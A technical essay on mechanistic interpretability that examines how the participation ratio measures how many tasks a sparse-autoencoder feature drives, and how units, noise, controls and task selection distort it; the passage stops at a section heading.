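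Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an ablation shifts the model's whole distribution over possible next words. It is never negative, so it avoids the problem of signs, although Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it also registers changes unrelated to the task. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the model's raw scores. If a feature shifts those scores ten times as much on one task as on each of nine similar tasks, its KL divergence is about 100 times as large on that task, and its participation ratio is close to 1.19. Anyone reporting a participation ratio therefore needs to state what they measured and whether they squared it.

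### One feature in three units

A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts these into probabilities. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, and accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the right answer has the highest logit. The same feature can score very differently depending on which of these three common performance measures is used.

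In an invented example, four tasks each have 100 questions with two possible answers. The loss on a question is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the logit difference. Each question is safe (m = 5), close (m = 0.5) or lost (m = −5). Ablating the feature lowers m by 1 on every question in all four tasks.

| Task | Questions | Fall in logit difference | Rise in loss | Accuracy points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
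| W | 100 safe | 1 | 0.011 | 0 |
| X | 80 safe, 20 close | 1 | 0.109 | 20 |
| Y | 45 safe, 10 close, 45 lost | 1 | 0.503 | 10 |
| Z | 100 lost | 1 | 0.996 | 0 |
| **PR** | | **4** | **2.09** | **1.8** |

Measured by logit difference, the feature drives every task equally. Measured by loss or accuracy, it drives about two tasks, but the two tasks differ between those measures. Task Z accounts for 61% of the total rise in loss and none of the lost accuracy, while task X accounts for 7% of the rise in loss and two thirds of the lost accuracy. This variation comes entirely from how close the model already was to changing its answer on each task.

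The unit also affects how concentrated real measurements are. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for the positions in a sentence where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact about the sentence's subject. They altered the subject, restored the model's original activations at one position at a time, and measured how far this recovered the right answer. With one way of altering the subject, the effects at its last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. If each ratio is treated as a list of two effects, the participation ratio is 1.44 effective positions for probability and 1.98 for logit difference.

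Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A transformer's layers add their contributions together, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend calculating several measures, partly because the logit difference may fall either because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose.

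This is a good argument for using the logit difference to find out what a feature does inside the model, but a weaker one for using it to find out which tasks would suffer without the feature. In the invented example, ablation changes no answers in tasks W and Z, so a user would notice no difference there.

### Tasks that cannot register an effect

Accuracy on task W is at the ceiling. All answers are right by a wide margin, so a moderate loss of confidence changes none of them. Accuracy on task Z is at the floor because all answers are already wrong. Both tasks enter the formula as zeros, as if the feature were irrelevant to them. If accuracy can change on only three of ten tasks, no feature can score above 3.

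*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a ceiling of this kind when GPT-2 completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Ablating fifteen SAE features that respond to particular names lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33 (10%), but accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.4%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that, in two combinations of model and task, ablating a group of attention heads reduced the margin of the right answer but left accuracy essentially unchanged. The paper recommends reporting both the margin and accuracy.

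At the other end of the scale, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tests a model on arithmetic it can hardly do. The average log-probability of the right answer was −7.44, corresponding to a probability of about 1 in 1,700. Accuracy was already too low to show further damage, but the log-probability could still fall.

Probabilities also can't fall below zero, which makes harmful units in particular harder to detect. When Zhang and Nanda changed a name in sentences like the one about the milk, the probability of the original right answer fell to 0.03 on average. Restoring a harmful head's original output could then lower it by 0.03 at most. Using probability, they missed one of two heads known to hurt performance. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads, though they could still find both using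 the logit difference.

Switching from accuracy to log-probability solves the problem at the floor but only partly at the ceiling, because the log-probability of the right answer can't rise above zero and barely changes near it. The logit difference has no such limit. If only accuracy is available, a task on which no ablation could plausibly change the accuracy should be excluded, and the maximum score lowered to match, because entering a zero for that task would make the feature look more specialised when its effect there wasn't measured.

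### Putting different tasks on one scale

Multiplying a feature's whole profile by one number doesn't change its score, but multiplying its effect on each task by a different number does. A loss of 2 points may be trivial on one task and severe on another, so researchers often rescale each task's effects before comparing them.

The table below shows the effects of a hypothetical feature on four tasks with baseline accuracies of 80%, 80%, 40% and 10%. The typical effect is the average absolute effect of all features on a task, which is 4, 0.5, 1 and 2 points for these four tasks. The percentile is the feature's rank among all features on that task.

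| Scale | Addition | Verb agreement | Translation | Code output | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.58 |
| Percentage of baseline lost | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 2.65 |
| Multiple of typical effect | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.24 |
| Percentile | 97 | 99 | 96 | 85 | 3.99 |

The first two scores are almost the same, so comparing scores alone would hide a change in which task the feature matters most for. That task is addition when effects are measured in points, and code output when they are measured as a percentage of the baseline.

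Dividing an effect by the baseline gives the share of the model's ability that depends on the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a version of this, the fraction by which an intervention reduces the logit difference. *A Implies B* (2024) instead rescales the logit difference using its average values on original and altered prompts, to keep the size of an effect between 0 and 1.

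Dividing a loss in accuracy by the baseline becomes unstable when the baseline is small. In one experiment in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), an ablation lowered accuracy from 1% to 0.25%. This is a loss of 75% of the baseline but only 0.75 percentage points, which would be three answers on a test of 400 questions. Multiple-choice tests also require subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. If guessing would get 25% right and the model gets 30%, only 5 points reflect ability, so a loss of 2 points is 40% of that ability, although it is only 7% of the raw score.

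Dividing a feature's effect on each task by the typical effect across features on that task shows where the feature stands out from the others. It also prevents a task on which every ablation does damage from dominating all the profiles. However, a feature's score then depends on which other features the researcher includes. If most features have no real effect on a task, the typical effect is mostly measurement noise, and dividing by it makes noise look as large as real effects on other tasks.

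Ranks are not affected by extreme values, but they discard most of the information that the participation ratio uses. An effect at the 99th percentile can be twice as large, relative to what is typical, as one at the 97th, yet their ranks are nearly equal. Ranks also inflate scores. If a feature had no consistent importance and its percentile on each task were random, with all values from 0 to 100 equally likely, its ranks would have a CV² of 1/3. It would score about T / (1 + 1/3), or three quarters of the maximum.

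Points lost and the fraction of the baseline lost are therefore easier to defend than ranks. Which of the two is better depends on whether the claim is about damage or dependence. Since the choice can change the score, a researcher should make it before seeing the results and also show the raw profile.

### Ablations, gradients and probes

All these choices assume that the entries are effects of ablations, but researchers often use estimates that take less compute. Guo, Li and Chen compared two such estimates with real ablations on eleven tasks, ranging from capital cities and antonyms to two-digit subtraction. They studied four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with one SAE.

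One estimate came from a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the answer's log-probability from the feature's signal at the last position of the prompt. Multiplying the probe's slope by how much an ablation changes this signal predicts the ablation's effect. The other estimate came from attribution patching, which uses gradients. The team then ablated individual features that an earlier statistical test had linked to each task. These comparisons covered seven to nine tasks per model.

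| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with ablation, gradient | Correlation with ablation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's percentages are below the 50% expected from random guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a miss. The probe uses only the last position, so it predicts no effect for any feature that is inactive there, even if the feature matters earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the effects and often got the sign wrong.

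Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap on a single task. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to lie about whether factual statements were true. They then ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random ones.

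A participation ratio built on probe scores would therefore describe how many tasks a feature is associated with, not how many it drives. Gradient estimates are much better, but the ratio squares the effect sizes, so a correct sign is not enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces large errors to the linear approximation behind attribution patching. In the two-answer example, if removing a feature lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0, the loss rises by 0.69. The gradient at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.03, which has the right sign but is about 20 times too small. If a feature supports several tasks that the model does very well, such underestimates could remove most of them from its profile.

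An error that multiplied a feature's effects on all tasks by the same factor would cancel out of the score. Guo and colleagues' correlations don't show whether the errors are of this kind, because they compare features and prompts within each task, while a participation ratio compares one feature's effects across tasks. The team also standardised the log-probabilities within each task, which is itself a choice of scale. No published test seems to compare participation ratios from gradients with those from ablations. Until one does, gradients are best used to select candidate features, and ablations to calculate the reported scores.

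The score also depends on whether the gradient is multiplied by the feature's activation. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, which measures how much the answer would change if the feature changed. A feature that never fires on a task can therefore rank high for that task. A participation ratio of these gradients would count tasks the feature could influence as well as tasks that currently depend on it.

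Even direct ablations need checking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares two pieces of code meant to remove single attention heads, one of them taken from an existing project. They intervened at different points in the layer, and the correlation between their results was only 0.06. Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

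## Why weak and rarely active features can score as high as busy ones

The participation ratio depends only on how a feature's importance is divided among the tasks, so a feature that barely affects the model can score as high as one that affects it strongly. Careful ablations make the importances more trustworthy, but they don't change this.

### Why overall size cancels

Multiplying every importance by the same non-zero constant c multiplies both (ΣI_t)² and ΣI_t² by c², so the score stays the same. If removing a feature lowers accuracy by 5 points on each of ten tasks, the feature scores 10. It would also score 10 if removing it lowered accuracy by 0.005 points on each.

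Any measure based only on shares leaves out a feature's total importance, but reporting that total beside the score supplies the missing information.

### Three ways to be busy

A feature can be busy in at least three ways. It can fire often, fire strongly when it does fire, or have a large total importance. The first two describe activity, which researchers can measure just by running the model on text, while measuring total importance requires ablations.

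Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured feature activity in more than 600 SAEs. They defined firing frequency as the share of inputs on which a feature's activation exceeds a small threshold. Total activation magnitude is the feature's average activation over all inputs, including those where it is inactive, so it combines how often and how strongly the feature fires. Mean dominance is the feature's share of the summed activation of all features on an input, averaged over inputs.

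In the median SAE, 3.3% of the features account for half of the total activation magnitude. The ten features that fire most often, out of thousands, supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. A breadth score that rose with activity would therefore tend to rank the same few features highest for any set of tasks.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But a feature's share of the SAE's activation doesn't measure its causal effect, which they acknowledge also depends on what later layers do with the feature.

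### Splitting importance into rate and effect

Zero ablation makes it possible to separate how often a feature fires from how much it matters when it fires. If the feature is silent on a prompt, setting it to zero changes nothing, provided that the researcher handles the SAE's error correctly. The average effect on a task therefore comes entirely from the prompts on which the feature fires:

I_t = r_t × e_t

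Here r_t is the share of task t's prompts on which the feature fires, and e_t is its average effect on those prompts. This split doesn't work with mean ablation, because mean ablation sets the feature to a non-zero value on prompts where it didn't fire.

The rate r_t can be written as r × a_t, where r is the feature's overall firing rate and a_t is its firing rate on task t relative to r. Because r is the same for every task, it cancels out of the participation ratio, while the differences between tasks remain. Four invented features illustrate this.

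| Feature | Firing rates on four tasks | Effects when firing | Importances | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% on each | 0.5 on each | 0.4 on each | 4 |
| F | 2% on each | 0.5 on each | 0.01 on each | 4 |
| G | 80%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.5 on each | 0.4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.15 |
| H | 80%, 8%, 8%, 8% | 0.1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 on each | 4 |

Feature E fires 40 times as often as feature F, but both score 4. Feature G has the same effect as E whenever it fires, but it scores as a specialist because nearly all its firing happens on one task. Feature H also fires mostly on one task, but its effects there are small enough that it is equally important to all four tasks. The score therefore depends on how a feature's firing is divided among tasks, but not on how often it fires overall.

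Calculating a second participation ratio from the firing rates shows where a low score comes from. For feature G, both ratios are 1.15, so uneven firing explains its whole score. For feature H, the ratio is 1.64 for firing rates and 4 for importances.

Similarly, if a feature fires twice as strongly on every task and the model responds roughly linearly, all its effects double and the score stays the same. If its effects level off on some tasks but not on others, the score changes.

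The effect e_t has to be measured on the prompts where the feature fires. Guo and colleagues prove that multiplying an average edit by the model's average sensitivity can give the wrong effect, because the two can vary together, and they name rarely firing features as a typical case. Suppose a feature fires with strength 5 on one prompt in ten, and the output responds to it only on those prompts, by 1 logit per unit of strength. Its average effect is 0.5 logits. But its average strength is 0.5 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, so multiplying them gives only 0.05. Multiplying the averages counts the firing rate twice, which exaggerates differences in firing between tasks.

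### Activity is a poor guide to effect

The split matters because active features are not always important. Hoang and colleagues compared consistently active features with similarly active controls across four tasks and three types of SAE. In all twelve combinations, removing the consistent features lowered accuracy more than removing the average control set did, with the difference ranging from 2.6 to 75.2 percentage points.

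The matching can't have been exact. The tested sets contained every feature that was active on at least 90% of the examples and fired reliably across prompt templates, so every control feature must have failed at least one of these criteria. Slightly less consistent firing is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points, but it might explain a gap of 2.6.

*From Correlation to Cause* also tests ten of its name features individually. Each fired on every prompt in which its name was the recipient, like Mary in the sentence about the milk. Removing one lowered the logit difference by between 0.30 and 1.16, so features with identical firing rates differed almost fourfold in effect.

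The paper also gives each feature a selectivity ratio, which is how many times more strongly it fires when its name is the recipient than when the same name is the giver. The ratios range from about 5 to 322 and have a correlation of −0.56 with the effects. This suggests that more selective features have smaller effects, but the evidence is weak. With only ten features, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.10. The most selective feature, which responds to "Sid", has an effect of 0.34 in this comparison but 0.85 on the original type of prompt in a later test. Using that value instead would weaken the correlation to about −0.09. The data don't support using selectivity in place of ablation, but they also don't establish that high selectivity indicates a small effect.

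The later test is more informative about breadth. Its prompts are reworded to end with phrases like "it was John who handed a bottle to". The features still fired strongly, but their average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. Treating the two wordings as two tasks gives the "Mary" feature, with effects of 0.92 and 0.74, a participation ratio of 1.98. The "Sid" feature, with effects of 0.85 and 0.08, scores 1.19, although its activity would suggest that it also serves both wordings.

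In the example from Guo and colleagues about the language spoken in Turkey, the feature whose removal made "Turkish" more likely was only 23rd in a ranking based on activity. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much but barely affected the probability of "Turkish". The team chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

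### When ignoring frequency helps and when it misleads

The participation ratio ignores a feature's overall firing rate, which is an advantage when measuring how many tasks the feature serves. A feature that carries a number from one step of a calculation to the next might fire rarely in ordinary text but serve arithmetic, unit conversion and code equally well. A score that rewarded frequency would rank it below a feature that fires on every full stop. To test whether breadth and frequency are related, a researcher needs a measure of breadth that doesn't already include frequency.

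A high score can mislead readers into thinking that a feature matters. Removing feature F from the earlier table would barely affect the model's performance, although its score is the maximum. Sorting a whole dictionary by participation ratio is especially risky because, if most features have little effect on most tasks, the top of the list may fill up with features whose tiny effects happen to be similar across tasks. Effects that small are also hard to distinguish from measurement error, which itself makes a feature appear to drive many tasks.

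### How noise imitates breadth

Ablating a feature on the same prompt twice normally gives the same result, so the error comes mainly from the choice of prompts. A feature might raise the score of the right answer on some prompts and lower it on others, with a true average effect of zero. In a limited sample of prompts, these effects won't cancel exactly. Zero-ablating a feature that never fires changes nothing, so its importances are all exactly zero and its participation ratio is left blank.

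Suppose a feature has no average effect on any of T tasks, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their absolute values average σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, which is the noise floor for each task. Their squares average σ². With many tasks,

PR ≈ (Tσ√(2/π))² / (Tσ²) = 2T/π ≈ 0.64T

The exact average for T tasks is 1 + (T − 1) × 2/π, which is 6.7 for ten tasks and 32 for fifty. A feature whose average effect is zero therefore appears to drive about two thirds of the tasks. Using more prompts doesn't help, because it reduces σ, which cancels out of the ratio.

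The result depends on how the researcher converts the measurements into importances. Squaring the effects gives about T/3, for the same reason as in the random vibration patterns that Clark and Del Maestro studied. Keeping only losses turns about half the entries into zeros and gives T/π, or 0.32T. On fifty tasks, the scores are about 17 and 16.

Noise also inflates the scores of features that affect only one task. Suppose a feature has an effect of 10 on one of fifty tasks and no effect on the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The 49 irrelevant tasks add about 0.80 each to the sum of absolute values, or 39 in total, compared with 10 from the relevant task. They add only about 49 to the sum of squares, compared with about 101 from the relevant task. The two sums are therefore about 49 and 150, which gives a score of about 49² / 150, or 16, although the true value is 1.

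More prompts help in this case because the real effect stays the same while the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts.

| Prompts per task | Real effect divided by noise | Typical PR |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 10 | 16 |
| 10 times as many | 32 | 4.8 |
| 100 times as many | 100 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 times as many | 1,000 | 1.08 |

A measurement would normally count as very precise if the effect were ten times as large as the noise. But the participation ratio adds up the errors from all the other tasks, so it requires more precise measurements as the number of tasks grows.

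Noise lowers the score of a generalist. A feature with real effects of 1 on all fifty tasks should score 50, but if the noise is also 1, it will score about 34. A feature with no effects scores almost the same, 32, from noise alone.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how noisy real effects are in GPT-2 small. They computed the exact effect of each connection between the model's components on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, in which case 25 prompts are enough to make the average effect ten times its standard error. With a fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and the same precision would then require more than 100 prompts.

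Méloux and colleagues interpret this variation as a fundamental instability, but for a strong component, averaging over a few hundred prompts would give a precise result. Even this precision may not be enough for the participation ratio when dozens of irrelevant tasks each add a little noise.

### Too few firings

A rarely active feature can also score too low. Suppose a feature fires on 0.2% of the prompts in each of fifty tasks and has the same effect every time. Its true score is 50. If the researcher uses 100 prompts per task, the feature will fire only about ten times. Ten firings can cover at most ten tasks, and some will probably fall on the same task, so the measured score is typically about 8.

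If all firings have the same effect and there are N of them, the approximate relationship is

1 / measured PR ≈ 1 / true PR + 1/N

Each firing is a ticket labelled with its task. The extra term arises because the first ticket goes back into the box, so the second draw has a 1/N chance of picking it again. This counts as a match but gives no information about how the feature's firings are divided among tasks. Drawing the second ticket without returning the first removes the problem. With n_t firings on task t, the chance of a match becomes Σn_t(n_t − 1) / [N(N − 1)], which on average equals the true chance.

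Replacing the mean effect on each task with the median does not solve the problem, because the median is zero for any feature that fires on fewer than half of the prompts, however large its effects are when it fires. Méloux and colleagues found that this choice can make a large difference. On one task with a Llama model, the circuit they built from summed effects had an overlap of 0.571 with a reference circuit. When they used medians and left the other settings unchanged, the overlap was 0.086.

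Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied a closely related bias in the eigenvalue version of the participation ratio. If researchers record Q neurons while presenting P stimuli, the measured dimension is typically too low:

1 / measured PR ≈ 1 / true PR + 1/P + 1/Q

The formula assumes that P, Q and the true dimension are large, and that no stimulus or neuron produces much stronger responses than the others. With 200 stimuli and 100 neurons, a true dimension of 50 would be measured as about 29.

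The bias arises because the usual calculation multiplies some measurements by themselves. Chun and colleagues leave out these products and average only over pairs of different stimuli and different neurons, which makes the numerator and denominator correct on average. The ratio still has a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't generally give an unbiased result. In simulations with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues also applied the correction to the activations of a Llama 3 model reading sentences in nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low.

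Squaring a noisy measurement also creates bias in the ratio over tasks, and correcting the numerator and denominator doesn't completely correct the score. The terms 1/P and 1/Q don't apply here, because researchers usually choose a fixed list of tasks instead of sampling them from a much larger population. Limited data can lower the score of a generalist that rarely fires, but it can also raise the score of a specialist whose other effects are mostly noise, so one can't assume that the score is too low.

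### Which remedies work

We can compare the remedies using three invented features and fifty tasks. The first feature has no real effects, the second has an effect of 10 on one task, and the third has an effect of 1 on every task. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on every task and is independent between tasks.

| Quantity | No effects | One effect of 10 | Fifty effects of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
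| True PR | blank | 1 | 50 |
| Typical measured PR | 32 | 16 | 34 |
| Typical PR after removing effects below 3 | usually blank | 1.1 | blank or very low |
| Total of signed effects (standard error 7) | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Sum of squared effects (noise alone gives 50 ± 10) | 50 | 150 | 100 |

The simplest remedy is to also report the total importance, keeping the signs of the effects so that positive and negative errors tend to cancel. A sum of absolute values would be about 40 even for a feature with no effects. The weak generalist's signed total of 50 is seven standard errors above zero, so it is easy to distinguish from a feature with no effects. The specialist is harder to distinguish because its total of 10 is only 1.4 standard errors above zero. The signed total can also be close to zero for a feature that helps some tasks and harms others.

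The sum of squares is far above the value expected from noise for both the specialist and the generalist. Together, the two totals show whether a feature has any effects worth dividing among tasks. A researcher can calculate the participation ratio only for features that pass at least one of these checks, and report the totals beside it. A large total doesn't explain why a feature matters, and some large ablation effects may have more to do with massive activations (a few extreme values inside the model), which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigates.

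**A minimum effect** works well for the specialist. Setting every effect smaller than three times the noise to zero lowers its score from 16 to about 1.1. But the same threshold removes all but about one of the weak generalist's fifty real effects. A threshold also produces false specialists when applied to many features. In a dictionary of 65,000 features with no real effects, noise alone would push about 8,000 past the threshold on at least one of the fifty tasks, and most of those would score exactly 1. Raising the threshold to four times the noise would reduce their number to about 200, but would remove even more real effects.

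Chun and colleagues multiply the responses from two separate trials, so that independent errors cancel on average. Researchers can do the same with ablations by dividing each task's prompts into two halves and multiplying the two average effects. This split-half product estimates the square of the true effect without the inflation that noise causes when a single average is squared. Errors that the halves share don't cancel, so prompts built from the same template should all go into the same half.

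Subtracting the estimated noise variance from each squared effect serves the same purpose. Neither method is enough for the participation ratio, because both correct only the denominator. For the specialist, the denominator falls from 150 to 100 but the numerator is still 49², so the score rises from 16 to 24, even further from the true value of 1. For a feature with no effects, the corrected denominator is close to zero, so the score can take almost any value.

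The numerator needs its own correction. One option is to decide the sign of each effect from half of the prompts and measure its size on the other half. For a task without a real effect, the sign is then random and the errors average out to zero. The specialist's sum becomes 10 on average, which is the correct value, but its standard error is also about 10. With 100 times as many prompts, the standard error falls to 1. Splitting the data is therefore useful only when the measurements are already fairly precise.

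A null distribution shows what scores to expect from features with no real effect. The comparison features must change the model's answers without helping or harming them on average, since inactive features produce only zeros. A researcher must also select these features on different prompts from those used for the comparison, because choosing features with small measured effects on the same prompts would make the noise look smaller than it is.

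Another way to produce a null is to flip the sign of the feature's effect on each prompt at random, recalculate the averages, and repeat this many times. This keeps the feature's firing rate and the sizes of its individual effects, but it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. With either null, testing the totals is better than testing the participation ratio, because the scores of features with no effects vary by about 2.4 around their average of 32, so the weak generalist's 34 would look unremarkable.

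Bootstrap intervals show how much a result depends on the particular prompts. The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. Méloux and colleagues recommend the method for circuits. Across three tasks and three models, two circuits from resampled data had an average overlap of 0.561, where 1 means identical circuits. New datasets from the same generators gave a higher overlap of 0.790, so resampling may exaggerate how much a fresh sample would change the result. Circuits are also especially sensitive because each connection is either included or not, whereas a participation ratio changes gradually unless the researcher adds a threshold.

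The bootstrap has a more serious weakness for the participation ratio, because resampling adds more noise to data that is already noisy. The specialist with a measured score of 16 would average about 21 across the resamples, and a 95% interval based on them would almost certainly exclude the true value of 1. The interval describes how much the score varies but doesn't correct its bias. Bootstrap intervals are more trustworthy for the individual importances and the signed total.

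### Controls matched on activity

None of these remedies shows whether a broad feature differs from other features that are just as active. So if a researcher claims, for example, that features with high participation ratios are more interpretable or more useful for new tasks, the difference could come from their activity instead of their breadth.

The weakest control matches only the number of units removed. *From Heads to Neurons* compares removing neurons shared between tasks with removing equally many random neurons, averaged over ten trials. This rules out the number of neurons removed as the sole cause of the damage, but the random neurons may have been much less active. The problem is worse for SAE features, because a randomly chosen feature is usually inactive and removing it has no effect. Hoang and colleagues' control is therefore much stricter, because it matches features on how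 often and how strongly they fire.

Zhang and Wang show how to match features individually. They had one language model write an explanation of what activates each feature, and a second model use it to rank three examples by how strongly the feature fires on them. Across all their SAEs, the second model ranked the examples perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Dominant features often fire frequently, so frequency alone might have caused the difference.

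To test whether firing frequency explains the gap, they paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one from the same SAE that had nearly the same frequency rank. Before matching, explanations fit the activity of dominant features 1.59 percentage points worse. When paired features had to rank within 5 percentiles of each other, the gap was 2.45 points (95% interval 1.24 to 3.67), so differences in frequency don't explain it. This comparison doesn't measure the features' causal effects.

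To test a claim about the participation ratio, a researcher would pair each high-scoring feature with a low-scoring one that has a similar overall firing rate, firing strength and total importance. Matching firing rates on each task separately is a narrower test, because it removes any breadth that comes from firing on many tasks and leaves only differences in the features' effects when they fire.

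Closer matching leaves more features without a partner. Only 55% of Zhang and Wang's dominant features had a partner within 5 percentiles, compared with 86% when they allowed a difference of 20. If the broadest features in a dictionary are also the most active, many of them may have no suitable partner, and the comparison will cover only the less extreme ones.

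## How the choice of tasks changes the score

The participation ratio depends on which tasks the researcher lists, so precise measurements and matched controls aren't enough to establish how many tasks a feature drives. A feature that matters only for arithmetic scores 1 if the list contains one arithmetic task. If the researcher replaces that task with five variants, such as sums in digits, sums in words and sums of three numbers, and the feature matters equally for all of them, its score rises to 5.

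Copying every task doubles every feature's score, so the ranking of features stays the same. Adding variants of one task raises only the scores of features that serve it, which can change the ranking. Han and colleagues studied cognitive domains with 46 tasks: 20 in formal reasoning (nine of them arithmetic), eight in language, nine in physical reasoning and nine in social reasoning. If a feature served only the nine arithmetic tasks, and served them equally, it would score 9. Under the same conditions, a feature for the eight language tasks would score 8, and a feature for one task in each of the four domains would score only 4, although it is arguably the most general of the three.

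### Comparing scores from different task sets

The participation ratio (PR) depends on both the number of tasks (T) and how even the effects are across them, so a score of 5 on ten tasks describes a different profile from a score of 5 on fifty. *Diversity analysis* separates the same two components in ecology. Researchers who want only the evenness usually rescale the score to PR/T or (PR − 1)/(T − 1). *Evenness indices once again* (Kvålseth, 2015) lists the second of these among eleven indices that run from 0 to 1.

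Dividing the participation ratio (PR) by the number of tasks (T) cancels the effect of copying every task. The other version, (PR − 1)/(T − 1), gives every perfect specialist 0 and every perfect generalist 1, whatever the number of tasks, but it doesn't quite cancel copying. For example, copying each of 10 tasks once raises a PR of 3 to 6, and this version of the score rises from 0.22 to 0.26.

Neither version corrects for an uneven mix of tasks. With one arithmetic task and five unrelated ones, a feature that affects only arithmetic has a PR/T of 0.17 and a (PR − 1)/(T − 1) of 0. Replacing the arithmetic task with five variants raises these values to 0.50 and 0.44. Adding tasks that the feature doesn't affect lowers both values. A feature with three equal effects has a participation ratio of 3 however many tasks are tested, but its PR/T is 0.3 on ten tasks and 0.06 on fifty.

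Intermediate values are hard to compare too. Kvålseth considers shares of 75% and 25% on two types, and shares of 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% on five. Each profile is halfway between complete concentration and complete evenness, so Kvålseth argues that an index should give both 0.5. But (PR − 1)/(T − 1) gives 0.60 and 0.375, and would give a halfway profile on fifty tasks only 0.06. This is because the participation ratio of a halfway profile never reaches 4, while the denominator, T − 1, keeps growing as tasks are added. Kvålseth prefers an index based on the distance between profiles, which equals 1 − √[(T/PR − 1)/(T − 1)] and gives 0.5 in all three cases. That index would still rise from 0 to 0.67 for the arithmetic feature when five variants replace one task.

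The safest comparison uses the same tasks for every feature and model, which can mean discarding data. Han and colleagues kept a task for a model only if the model solved both versions of at least 60% of its problem pairs. This left between 35 and 46 tasks per model, so the highest possible score would also differ between models. The six models had 29 tasks in common, and a fair comparison of participation ratios would use only those.

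### Grouping and weighting related tasks

A researcher can reduce the effect of duplicates by combining related tasks into families before calculating the score. Each family's importance can be the total or the average of its tasks' importances. Totals give more influence to families with many tasks, while averages give every family the same influence.

Another option is to keep the tasks separate but give each one a weight w_t, such as one fifth for each of five variants. Multiplying the importances by these weights and applying the usual formula doesn't help. The arithmetic feature would still score 5, because all five of its effects shrink by the same factor. The weight has to appear once in each sum:

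weighted PR = (Σw_t I_t)² / Σw_t I_t²

For five equal effects of size c, the two sums are c and c², so the score is 1.

The table compares these corrections on a set of five arithmetic variants and five unrelated tasks that each form their own family. Each feature affects the listed tasks equally and no others. The method in the last row treats the variants as 80% similar.

| Method | Five variants | All ten tasks | One variant | One variant and one unrelated task |
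|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Family totals | 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Family averages | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Task weights | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Similarity of 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.85 | 1 | 2 |

All four corrections bring the arithmetic feature's score close to 1, but they give different scores to other features. Averages and weights give the feature that serves all ten tasks a score of 6, one for each family. Totals give it 3.33, because half of its importance falls on arithmetic. Averages dilute the effect of a feature that serves only one of the five arithmetic variants. Weights count that variant as a fifth of a family, so that feature's score can fall below 1.

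Averages are a sensible default when the variants are close to interchangeable. If they aren't, a researcher can report one score across families and another within each family. The two levels fit together exactly when the score across families uses totals. If S_f is the share of importance that falls on family f, and PR_f is the participation ratio within it, then

1/PR = Σ(S_f² / PR_f)

For example, if half of a feature's importance is spread evenly over the five variants and the other half is on translation, 1/PR is 0.25/5 + 0.25/1 = 0.3. The overall score is then 3.33, although the feature drives only two families of tasks. With ten variants instead of five, the score would be 3.64.

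### Similarity instead of fixed groups

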